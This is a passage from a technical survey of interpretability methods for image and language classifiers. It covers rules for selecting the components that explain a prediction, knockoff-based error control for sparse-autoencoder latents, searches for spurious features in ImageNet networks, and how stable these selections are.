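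In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the person likes. The listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4, and the model predicts "young". The differences for the four answers are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49, and those of the fixed answers must add up to more than 12.26 to guarantee the prediction. The first two add up to 12.33, so liking station 1 and disliking station 2 are enough, whatever the person thinks of the other two.

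The stricter definition can select components that none of the rules based on positive contributions would list. Suppose that every activation in the worked example can range from 0 to 4, and consider only A and B. Component 4 has an activation of 1 and lowers A's margin by 0.9, but at 4 it would lower it by 3.6. This difference of 2.7 is the largest for any component, followed by 2.1 for component 2. Fixing both leaves a margin of at least 0.8, so the smallest set is components 4 and 2. Component 4 is included even though it counts against A, because A would have lost if component 4 had been much more active.

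Under this definition, a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, because the guarantee already covers every value of that feature. If sufficiency is instead tested by setting the other components to zero, adding a component may make the set insufficient. For example, component 3 alone gives A, but components 3 and 4 together give 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the prediction changes to B.

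The drawback is that the result depends on the allowed ranges. The activations of a network's last layer are related, so there may be no image that produces the worst case, in which each activation takes its most harmful value. If so, wide ranges add components to the explanation that matter only in this impossible case.

### Training a head with fewer features

A researcher can avoid a long tail of dropped terms by removing the weights that produce it. Wong and colleagues keep the network up to the feature vector and fit a new linear head with the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights $\beta$:

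$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha \sum_j |\beta_j|\right)$$

The second sum pushes many weights to exactly zero, while the first keeps the remaining weights small. $\alpha$ balances the two, and raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of heads with different values of $\lambda$, which took hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet. For their main experiments they chose the sparsest head whose validation accuracy was within 5 percent of the best. This still requires someone to choose a cut-off, but they can now compare the measured accuracy of the models they are choosing between.

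Another test measured how much of each head's accuracy comes from the features with the largest weights. With the ordinary head, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 74.0 percent on ImageNet using all features, 58.5 percent using only the top ten, and 55.2 percent using only the others. With the sparse head, it had 72.2 percent using all features, 69.8 percent using only the top ten, and 10.8 percent using only the others. A list of ten features describes the sparse head much better, because that head loses most of its accuracy without them.

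The contrast was starker for a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With its ordinary head, the top five features gave 53.1 percent accuracy, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and the rest gave 91.3 percent. With a sparse head, the top five gave 90.4 percent and the rest 50.9 percent. On a task with ten types of scene, however, the ordinary head reached 83.6 percent with only the top ten features and 81.2 percent without them, so either set was enough by itself.

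Wong and colleagues ranked features by absolute weight, so these results do not show how well selecting the features with the largest contributions would have worked. The new head is 1.8 points less accurate on ImageNet, so its predictions must differ from the original head's for at least 1.8 percent of the images, and its weights cannot explain the original head's predictions for those images.

### Counting components without a cut-off

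Sometimes we only want to know whether a logit comes from a few components or many. The effective number of components answers this without dropping any. Divide each positive contribution by their total to get shares $p_j$, compute the entropy of the shares, and take its exponential:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

$N$ is $n$ when $n$ components contribute equally, and 1 when a single component supplies everything. In the worked example, the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.125 and 0.075, so $N$ is 3.2. Small contributions raise $N$ gradually, so it does not jump when a component crosses a threshold.

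$N$ depends on the choice of formula. A common alternative, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives more weight to large components and yields 2.8 in the example. The treatment of signs matters more. With absolute contributions, component 4 also counts, and the entropy formula gives 3.7. For the house number, only one component contributes positively to "3", so $N$ is 1 and does not reflect the tail of small contributions. The absolute contributions to the margin of "3" over "9" give 13.4, which correctly reflects the many small terms involved.

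The number also depends on the decomposition. Dooms and colleagues report a similar kind of effective dimension for the connections between layers in their digit network. For one connection, it was 100.5 with singular value decomposition, a standard method, and 13.3 with their own method, which takes the whole network into account. The two methods used different directions to describe the same layers.

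An effective number $N$ can help to choose how many components to keep, but not which ones. For example, one might keep three components when $N$ is 3.2. Reporting $N$ can also warn readers when a list leaves out most of the evidence, as a list of three does when $N$ is 40.

### Controlling false selections

Statisticians select variables with rules that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections among all those made. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values (2025)* describes the problem these rules address, which is that methods that rank variables by importance usually give no guarantee about the subset selected from the ranking.

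For a single image, it is unclear what would count as a false selection, because component 2's contribution of 2.4 to A's logit is calculated without sampling error. Chance can affect the selection when we generalize from a sample of images to a whole class, or when we search thousands of latents for those related to a label. If we test 32,000 latents, many will correlate with the label by chance.

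Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called knockoffs to this second problem. The knockoff of a latent is an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but is made without looking at the labels. The researcher fits a classifier to the originals and the copies together, and subtracts the absolute coefficient of each copy from that of its original. Call the difference $W_j$. For a latent that adds no information about the label, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many useless latents have strongly positive ones. The rule keeps all latents with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

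$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target rate and # means "the number of".

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAE has 32,768 latents, and he tested the 512 with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the cut-off was 0.158 and the rule kept 129 latents.

He concludes that about 75 percent of the tested latents carry no relevant signal, but a latent can miss the cut-off because the sample was too small. He states that at most 10 percent of the 129 are false, but the guarantee covers only the average over repeated experiments, so the share in this one could be higher. He reads the most negative values as a sign of misleading latents, although under the method's assumptions useless latents would produce such values by chance.

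The guarantee also requires knockoffs with the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were normally distributed, a doubtful approximation for SAE latents that are zero on most inputs. *SelectPFN (2026)*, which combines knockoffs with a pretrained network for choosing variables, notes that on real data the guarantee holds only as far as the approximation is accurate.

Knockoffs also differ from contributions in that they test whether a latent adds information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. The sixth component from the discussion of Shapley values has zero weight for A but always has the same activation as component 2. Neither adds information once we know the other, so a knockoff test gives no basis for selecting either, even though component 2 contributes 2.4 to A's logit.

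Two methods apply such tests to image classifiers. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to learn concepts from images and uses knockoffs to select the ones important for the classification. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) tests which concepts matter to a fixed classifier's predictions, with separate tests for a whole dataset and for a single image. It also controls the false discovery rate when testing many concepts.

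Limiting false associations does not ensure that the selected latents have a large effect on the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, illustrate this with the language model Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance test with a correction for false discoveries selected 39 latents for this type of task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, so the 23rd had been lowering that probability. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

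Their wider comparison covered four language models with SAEs and eleven tasks. For each task, they used each method to select up to ten latents and measured the average effect of removing them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient-based attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or the coefficients of a linear classifier in every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by the importance test in three of the four models, but the importance test did better on average in Gemma-2-2B.

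Researchers can instead apply error control to the measured effects. *Certified Interventional Fidelity (2026)* treats the evaluation of an explanation as a step-by-step experiment and computes confidence intervals for the effects of interventions. These intervals remain valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and uses them to choose the next inputs. With ordinary intervals, a researcher who kept testing each component until its effect looked large enough would select too many components by chance.

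## What have people learned about image classifiers from the selected components?

A spurious feature is a cue that often accompanies a class without belonging to it, such as the water around a duck. A classifier that relies on such cues can do well on test pictures, which contain the same cues, but fail in other settings. Two research groups searched ImageNet classifiers for spurious features by selecting a few components per class and asking people what those components respond to. People can't inspect all 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, so they can find a cue only if its component passes the selection rule. The two groups used different rules and found different cues.

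### Five neurons per class

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) averaged each neuron's contribution to a class logit over the training images that the network assigned to that class, and kept the five neurons with the highest averages. The network was an adversarially robust ResNet-50, whose training included images slightly altered to mislead it. Adjusting an image to activate a neuron in such a network more strongly tends to produce a recognisable pattern, whereas with an ordinary network the result usually looks like noise.

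Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each neuron. They saw the five pictures that activated it most among those the network assigned to the class, together with heatmaps and adjusted pictures. They decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority view became its label. Singla and Feizi chose 232 classes from those on which several networks were most or least accurate. Of the 1,160 neurons, five per class, the workers judged 160 to be spurious, in 93 classes. They judged all five neurons spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

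The limit of five probably left some cues out. Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious neurons at every rank from first to fifth, and more at ranks four and five than at the first three. They conclude that a thorough search may need to go beyond rank five.

To test other networks, they took the 65 images from a class's training set that most activated a neuron, and added noise where the neuron's heatmap was bright. Without noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 percent of the pictures in the duck class "drake". Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut this accuracy by at least 41.5 points, whereas noise on regions such as the bird's head cut it by at most 4.6 points.

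The class "drake" is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 percent more than noise on some region of the object. This criterion is lenient, because one pair of regions is enough to meet it. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

Neuhaus and colleagues credit the same method with a higher count, 630 spurious features in 357 classes. That count must come from a wider search, because the original search covered only 232 classes. The source is probably *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), which builds on the original study. If the wider search covered five neurons for each of the 1,000 classes, 12.6 percent of those neurons were spurious, close to the 13.8 percent in the original.

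### Principal components of the contributions

In 2022, Neuhaus and colleagues started from the same contributions but looked at how they vary within a class. For class $c$, let $\psi$ be the list of contributions in one image, so that $\psi_j = W_{cj} z_j$. If $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, the logit is $F_c = b_c + \mathbf 1\cdot\psi$. Let $\bar\psi$ be the average list over the class's training images, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the principal components of the lists, written as directions of length 1 in order of decreasing variance. With all of them kept, there is no residual:

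$$\psi - \bar\psi = \sum_l \big(v_l\cdot(\psi-\bar\psi)\big)\,v_l$$

Adding up the entries on each side gives the logit as a sum over principal components:

$$F_c = b_c + \mathbf 1\cdot\bar\psi + \sum_l \alpha_l, \qquad \alpha_l = (\mathbf 1\cdot v_l)\,\big(v_l\cdot(\psi-\bar\psi)\big)$$

The first two terms are the same for every image, and $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of component $l$. The second factor of $\alpha_l$ measures how far the image lies from the average along the direction $v_l$, and the first factor converts that distance into a change in the logit. Principal component analysis does not determine the sign of $v_l$, but reversing it changes the sign of both factors, so $\alpha_l$ stays the same.

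In the worked example, the neurons contribute 4.0, 2.4, 1.0, −0.5 and 0.6 to A. Suppose their average contributions over A's training images are 4.0, 1.6, 1.0, −0.5 and 0, and one principal component has the direction (0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). The image differs from the average by 0.8 in neuron 2 and 0.6 in neuron 5, so it lies 1 unit along this direction. The entries of the direction add up to 1.4, so $\alpha_l$ is 1.4. This accounts for the whole difference between the image's logit of 7.5 and the class average of 6.1. The component includes neuron 5, whose average contribution is zero, but not neuron 1, whose average contribution is the highest.

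A component can vary a lot without affecting the logit. If one neuron's contribution always rises by as much as another's falls, the entries of the direction sum to zero, so $\alpha_l$ is zero in every image. Selecting components by variance alone is therefore not enough, and Neuhaus and colleagues added a second step.

They took the 128 highest-variance components for each class, again in a robust ResNet-50. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximise $\alpha_l$. They then kept the ten components whose generated images received the highest probability for the class. This step favours cues they call harmful, meaning that the network can predict the class from the cue alone, without the class object.

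A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image and the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, all with heatmaps. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image showed mainly something other than the class object, the training images all showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

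### Why 630 and 322 are not comparable

The larger count does not mean that ranking by average contribution finds more cues, because the two searches also differed in the robust networks they used, the number of components they inspected per class (five in one, ten in the other) and their standards of proof. Singla and Feizi wanted to find any spurious feature and accepted a vote of three to two, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues required both labellers to agree and the generated image to show the cue.

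Both counts are also of components, so a cue that several components show can be counted more than once. For the class "groom", four of the top five neurons had nearly the same pictures and heatmaps. The workers labeled three of them as spurious and one as part of the object, so nearly identical evidence received opposite labels and added three to the count.

Even so, each search flagged classes that the other did not. The neuron search flagged 357 classes and the principal-component search 233, so at least 124 of the neuron search's classes are missing from the principal-component list, though the stricter criteria may explain many of those. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their 233 classes for further tests, and the neuron search had reported nothing spurious in 46 of them.

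### How the hummingbird's feeder was missed

To compare the rules fairly, Neuhaus and colleagues computed principal components on Singla and Feizi's network. The top five neurons for "hummingbird" all showed similar pictures of the bird. None of them picked out the feeders in the hummingbird pictures, but one of the top five principal components did.

The feeder, like the snow in the fox photographs, appears too rarely to have a high average contribution. Suppose a feeder component adds 3 to the logit in the 15 percent of pictures that clearly show a feeder and nothing in the others, while a component for the bird's shape adds between 0.8 and 1.2 in every picture. The bird component ranks higher by average contribution, at about 1.0 compared with 0.45 for the feeder component. Ranking by variance reverses the order, because the variance is about 1.15 for the feeder component and at most 0.04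 for the bird component.

Duplicates make the problem worse because several neurons that respond to the same thing can fill all five places. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues counted how often two of a class's five neurons shared a top picture, which could happen up to 50 times. The worst class had 28 matches for neurons and 10 for principal components. The components overlap less because their directions are at right angles, but in that worst class, "lumbermill", two pairs of components still showed largely the same tree trunks and planks.

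The comparison over all classes measures how varied the pictures are, not how many more spurious features the second rule would find on the same network. Ranking by variance, like any class-average baseline, also misses a cue that is equally active in every picture.

### Photographs that show only the cue

Adding noise to part of a photograph can introduce artefacts, and the result depends on how well the heatmap fits the cue. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for real photographs that showed the cue without the class object. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and inspected the top 625 that their robust network assigned to the class. For "freight car", whose cue is graffiti, 179 of the 625 showed no freight car, yet three ordinary networks also gave them that label. For "hummingbird" there were 77 such pictures, many of them of red flowers.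 OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so they also searched Flickr. The networks labelled two of the feeder pictures "hummingbird" even though they showed bees on the feeder and "bee" is an ImageNet class.

The same approach was used to build a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 classes. Two people confirmed that each picture showed the cue but not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. Because of this last condition, we can't use the set to estimate how often networks mistake a feeder for a hummingbird. It is more useful for comparing networks.

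For each class, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a network gives the class a higher probability on a random ordinary test picture of the class than on a random picture with only the cue. A perfect network would score 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The average over the 100 classes was 0.630 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.851 for an ordinary one.

Vision Transformers did better with a larger training set. One trained only on the usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850, and one pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.917. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing them from flagpoles and hummingbirds.

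A network can have a high AUC and still misclassify many pictures, because the AUC compares probabilities regardless of which class the network predicts. One network scored 0.93 for "quill", whose cue is handwriting, yet labelled more than 70 percent of the handwriting pictures "quill". For "puck", one network assigned every cue picture to the class. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that the puck is too small in the training pictures for the network to have learned it, so the network recognises the players and the edge of the rink instead.

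### Removing the cue's contribution

Neuhaus and colleagues call their correction for cues such as the feeder SpuFix. For a class with flagged components $S_c$, it subtracts all their positive contributions from the logit:

$$F_c^{\text{fixed}} = F_c - \sum_{l\in S_c}\max(\alpha_l, 0)$$

If the component that contributes 1.4 in the worked example were spurious, removing its contribution would lower A's logit from 7.5 to 6.1. The network would still predict A, because B's logit is 5.6. The correction leaves negative contributions in place, since the negative end of a direction can correspond to something else. It requires no retraining.

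On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. The AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes. For "bookshop", it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The initial score of 0.332 means that pictures with only the cue, storefronts, usually received a higher "bookshop" probability than pictures of actual bookshops. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that part of the lost accuracy is harmless, because some test pictures do not show the class object after cropping, and the network had been labelling them correctly from the cue alone.

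This test is somewhat circular because the researchers used $\alpha_l$ both to find the pictures and to correct the logit. They therefore collected ten new cue pictures for each of three classes without using the network or its components.

| Class and cue | Wrong predictions before | After | Average class probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
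| Gondola (buildings, canal) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Thirty pictures are few, but the improvement does not seem to come only from the way the larger set was built.

To correct another network, the method finds the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images. The gains are much smaller in these other networks. ConvNeXt-L's score rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and that of VOLO-D5, a transformer, rose from 0.882 to 0.907. Neither lost accuracy. Both networks already depended less on the cues, and the matching direction may capture only part of each cue.

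### Generated pictures as a later test

Others can test the claims from both searches by changing a picture so that a flagged component becomes more or less active. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) did this in *DiG-IN* with Stable Diffusion, a network that generates realistic images. They started from a real photograph and adjusted the generator's inputs to raise or lower one component's activation, while penalising changes to the class object.

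One neuron that the workers had labelled spurious for "fiddler crab" responded to sand. Raising it produced more sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. These edits greatly changed the probability of "fiddler crab" while hardly changing the crab. Augustin and colleagues also raised a principal component for "great white shark" in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The generator altered the surface of the water, and the network predicted "great white shark" although no shark had appeared and the fireboat and alligator were still visible.

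They also measured the share of each neuron's heatmap that lay outside the class object, for four neurons labelled spurious and four labelled as part of the object. As expected, the share was larger for the spurious neurons. However, the method protects the object and changes the background, which increases the share for both groups. All three researchers had also worked on the principal-component search, so this is not an independent replication.

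The networks in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. In 2025, Dreyer and colleagues searched CLIP models and also found misleading backgrounds, so training on much larger image collections has not removed such cues.

### Finding the region behind a feature

VisionLogic searches for the region to blur in its blur test. For each feature in the prediction-preserving prefix, Geng and colleagues compute a heatmap of the feature's activation, draw boxes around the areas above 60 percent of its maximum, and blur the image inside them. If the feature stays above its activation threshold, they lower the cut-off in steps of 5 percentage points, down to 10 percent, which usually enlarges the boxes. If the feature is still active at 10 percent, they repeat the search with a second kind of heatmap. They accept the first set of boxes for which blurring switches the feature off.

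On 100 validation images per network, the search succeeded for 274 of 276 features in the Vision Transformer and for 116 of 129 in ResNet-50. The accepted boxes covered a median of 24 percent of the image in the Vision Transformer and 46 percent in ResNet-50. Geng and colleagues compared this with a search that placed rectangles of about the same size at random. In ResNet-50, the random search still succeeded for 105 of the 129 features, with a median area of 61 percent.

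The heatmaps therefore help find smaller regions, but passing the blur test is weak evidence that a feature responds to a particular region. The threshold is lenient, and if a feature's activation is only slightly above it, a small disturbance almost anywhere may switch the feature off. Geng and colleagues also note that the blur itself can change an activation by making the picture unlike those the network was trained on.

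One ResNet-50 feature often marked the beaks of different birds, including jays, vultures and kites. Two features marked fox ears, including the one that also marked church tops. The same kind of duplication filled the top five places with similar neurons in the search for spurious features.

### A study with people

Geng and colleagues also tested whether these explanations help people predict a network's output. They recruited 531 people online, of whom 465 passed the screening. Each person worked on one pair of animals and saw one kind of explanation. In three rounds, participants studied 5, 10 and then 15 pictures with explanations and the network's predictions. After each round, they guessed what the network would predict for seven new pictures shown without explanations.

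One group saw no explanations and another saw ordinary saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect the output most. Two more groups saw explanations from the older methods ACE and CRAFT. ACE clusters similar image segments into concepts, while CRAFT extracts concepts from activations and measures how changing each concept affects the prediction. The table gives each group's utility, which is its average accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations.

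| Explanation | Husky or wolf (finding a bias) | Otter or beaver (finding a non-obvious strategy) | Kit fox or red fox (understanding errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saliency map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

For huskies and wolves, people who saw VisionLogic's explanations guessed correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for people who saw none. VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative. For otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than showing no explanation ($p = 0.16$). People without explanations already guessed correctly 89 percent of the time there, which left little room for improvement, and only 18 people saw VisionLogic's explanations. In the fox task, none of the explanations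 raised accuracy, and the differences among the five groups were not significant ($p = 0.058$).

The study compares complete methods, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from selecting features by their contribution. VisionLogic also differs from ACE and CRAFT in the components it starts from and the blur test used to choose which regions people see. The display format is less likely to explain the gain, because all three methods showed regions as boxes, though the size and number of boxes could still have mattered. To test the selection rule separately, a study would need to show one group boxes found with the same blur test, but for features chosen another way, such as by activation alone.

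## Is the same set of components selected when the input, the data or the decomposition changes?

The set of selected components can change for five reasons. The input image may change, perhaps only slightly. A class summary may average over a different sample of images. The researcher may retrain the classifier from another random seed. The dictionary that defines the components may have a different seed or size. Finally, the researcher may move the cut-off, say from ten components to twelve.

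With a new image or a retrained classifier, the list of selected components may change because the evidence being explained has changed. Changing the sample, the dictionary or the cut-off does not change the network or its predictions, so any resulting change in the list comes from how we sampled or described the network.

### Comparing two lists

The usual measure of agreement between two selected sets $S$ and $T$ is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both divided by the number in either:

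$$J(S,T) = \frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

The overlap between two sets is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} share one of their three distinct components, so their overlap is 1/3. Two random lists of ten from ResNet-50's 2,048 features would share 0.05 components on average, so almost any overlap exceeds chance. A stricter test is to compare the overlap with that between lists for different classes, because a rule might return much the same components for every class.

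Rank correlation compares the whole order instead of the selected set. In Spearman's version, $d_j$ is the difference between component $j$'s places in two rankings of $n$ components without ties, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose that, in the worked example, component 3's activation falls from 2 to 1.5 and component 5's rises from 1 to 1.3. Their contributions to A become 0.75 and 0.78, so they swap places. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is 0.9, but the overlap between the old and new top three is 0.5. With thousands of components, most contributions are near zero, so a rank correlation depends mainly on components that would not appear in any explanation.

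Neither measure accounts for the size of the contributions. Components 1 and 2, which are in both top threes, supplied 6.4 of the 7.4 that the original three contributed, so the swap matters less than an overlap of 0.5 suggests.

Both measures also assume that we can recognise a component from one list in the other. Matching by number works for neurons of the same network but not for latents from separate dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's latents does not change what it computes, so they pair the latents of two dictionaries before comparing them. They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if both runs give it the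 same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

We cannot use cosine similarity to match component directions between two separately trained classifiers, because their activation spaces have different axes. We can still pair components whose activations rise and fall together over the same images.

### How much change a selection tolerates

For a rule that keeps the $k$ largest contributions, we can calculate how much change the selected set withstands. Let $c_{(k)}$ and $c_{(k+1)}$ be the contributions in places $k$ and $k+1$. The set stays the same if every contribution changes by less than half the gap between them:

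$$\tfrac12\big(c_{(k)} - c_{(k+1)}\big)$$

The same $k$ components are selected if every score changes by less than half the gap between the $k$th highest score and the next one. Every selected component starts at least half the gap above the midpoint between those two scores, and every other component starts at least half the gap below it, so none can cross it. If scores can change by half the gap or more, the set might change, because the $k$th score could fall and the next one rise by half the gap, leaving them tied.

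In the worked example, the contributions to A are 4.0, 2.4, 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5. The limit is 0.7 for $k=2$ and 0.2 for $k=3$, so a list of two is much more robust than a list of three. Dividing these limits by the weights gives the allowed changes in activation. For $k=3$, component 3 can lose just under 0.4 while component 5 gains just under 0.33 without changing the list.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since adding 1 to every contribution would leave the order unchanged. The limit also depends on whether the contributions are to A's logit or to its margin over B. The contributions to the margin are 2.1, 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.9, so for $k=2$ the limit is only 0.05. For the same image, the selection for A's logit can therefore be stable when the selection for the margin is not.

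With a fixed cut-off, the selection stays the same as long as each contribution stays on its side of the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.8, components 3 and 5 each have a margin of 0.2. The rule that collects 80 percent of the positive contributions has no margin here, because components 1 and 2 supply exactly 80 percent. Raising component 3's activation from 2 to 2.2 increases its contribution to 1.1 and the total to 8.1. Components 1 and 2 then supply only 79 percent, so the rule adds component 3. A slight increase in component 5's contribution would also cause the rule to add component 3, because any increase in the total raises the target.

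The prediction-preserving prefix can change even when the prediction does not. If component 1's activation fell from 4 to 2.3, component 2 would rank first and would be enough by itself to yield the prediction A. The prefix would shrink from components 1 and 2 to component 2 alone, although the full network would still predict A by a margin of about 2.1.

In a class summary, sampling error has the same effect as a change in the contributions. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. The feeder component that adds 3 in 15 percent of hummingbird pictures has a standard deviation of about 1.07. If its average were 0.1 above that of the next component, the limit would be 0.05, and we would need about 460 pictures just to reduce the standard error to that limit. Rare components are more at risk. If 2 percent of fox photographs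 show snow, a random sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them, which would make the snow component's average zero.

### From one input to another

For class logits in image classifiers, the evidence comes from counts by Geng and colleagues. They found that the list of features selected for a single image was much shorter than the list for its class, and that new images seldom added a feature to the class list.

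Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied how the selection of internal units varies across inputs in five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used a version of integrated gradients to score each unit's effect on the log-probability of the correct answer, and kept the top 10 percent. A task's common set contains the units selected in at least half of its prompts. They define reuse as the average share of a prompt's selected units that belong to this common set.

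Median reuse was 88.6 percent when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9 percent when they were single neurons in those blocks. The difference is partly due to the small number of heads and blocks. Gemma-2-2B has only 234, so 10 percent is about 24, and its 26 MLP blocks filled nearly all of those places regardless of the prompt.

Li and Subramani compared the reuse of SAE latents and neurons in Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE of about 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers. Mean reuse was 17.3 percent for latents and 9.4 percent for neurons, compared with more than 90 percent on every task for heads and blocks. Most of the gain over neurons came from one task, adding two-digit numbers, where reuse was 41 percent for latents and 4 percent for neurons. They also tested SAEs with four times as many latents on three tasks. Reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition.

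A selection can have high reuse and still be uninformative about the task. When Li and Subramani removed the heads and blocks common to one task, accuracy on that task fell only 0.7 points more than when they removed the sets for other tasks, so these were largely components that the model needs for every task. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

A common set can also leave out the latents that decide individual cases. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the 256 latents in the common set left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each prompt's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that identify the name differ between prompts. A class summary could fail in the same way if an image classifier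 relied on different cues for different images of the class.

The selection also depended heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated it with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. On the same input, the scores that relevance patching and integrated gradients gave to heads and blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The common sets the two methods produced for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between two different tasks scored by integrated gradients. At a linear head, the usual methods give the same contributions if they share a baseline, so this problem does not arise.

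### When the SAE makes its own selection

Many SAEs select latents before we compute their contributions. A TopK SAE gives every latent a score, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores as activations and sets the rest to zero. If a latent is just below the cut-off, a tiny change in the input can therefore raise its activation from zero to about the cut-off score. If that score is 2 and the latent's weight for a class is 0.5, its contribution jumps from 0 to about 1. A small change in the input therefore doesn't guarantee the small changes in contributions that we need to apply the half-gap condition.

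*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often such jumps occur in small language models. Li set one latent to zero in an SAE at one layer and checked whether the SAE at the next layer still selected the same latents. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the selection changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When the latent was reduced by a tenth instead, the selection changed in 19 to 25 percent. Li also proves a half-gap condition for the SAE's own scores, but the latent just below the cut-off was usually very close to the cut-off.

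When removing a latent changed the selection, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations. In two ReLU SAEs, where activations reach zero gradually, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5 percent. The selection rule inside the SAE therefore affects stability, separately from the rule that shortens the explanation.

Much of this turnover may have little effect on the model's output. Li tested one output, the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms in a sentence. He predicted how removing or weakening a latent would change this difference, then compared the prediction with the actual change. Predictions that allowed latents to enter and leave the selection had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for predictions that kept the original selection and 0.237 for predicting no change. The entering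 and leaving latents changed the reconstruction by more than the activations had changed, and in the model a change in the residual cancelled the excess. In a classifier, too, the selected latents could change substantially while the logit barely changed, if a change in the residual offset the difference.

### Splitting one component into four

If we replace component 2 in the worked example with four identical latents, each contributes a quarter of the old amounts: 0.6 to A, 0.075 to B and 0.375 to C. The logits remain 7.5, 5.6 and 3.0, but every selection rule in the table gives a different result.

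| Selection rule | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of at least 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Three largest contributions | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 and one of five tied components |
| 80% of positive contributions | 1, 2 | 1, 3 and three of five tied components |
| Prediction-preserving prefix | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

The five tied components are the four new latents and component 5. The cut-off drops all four latents, although together they still supply 2.4. The prefix stops after component 3, where the logits are 5.0 for A and 4.8 for B. A reader of that prefix would credit component 3 with giving A its lead, but most of the lead comes from the omitted latents.

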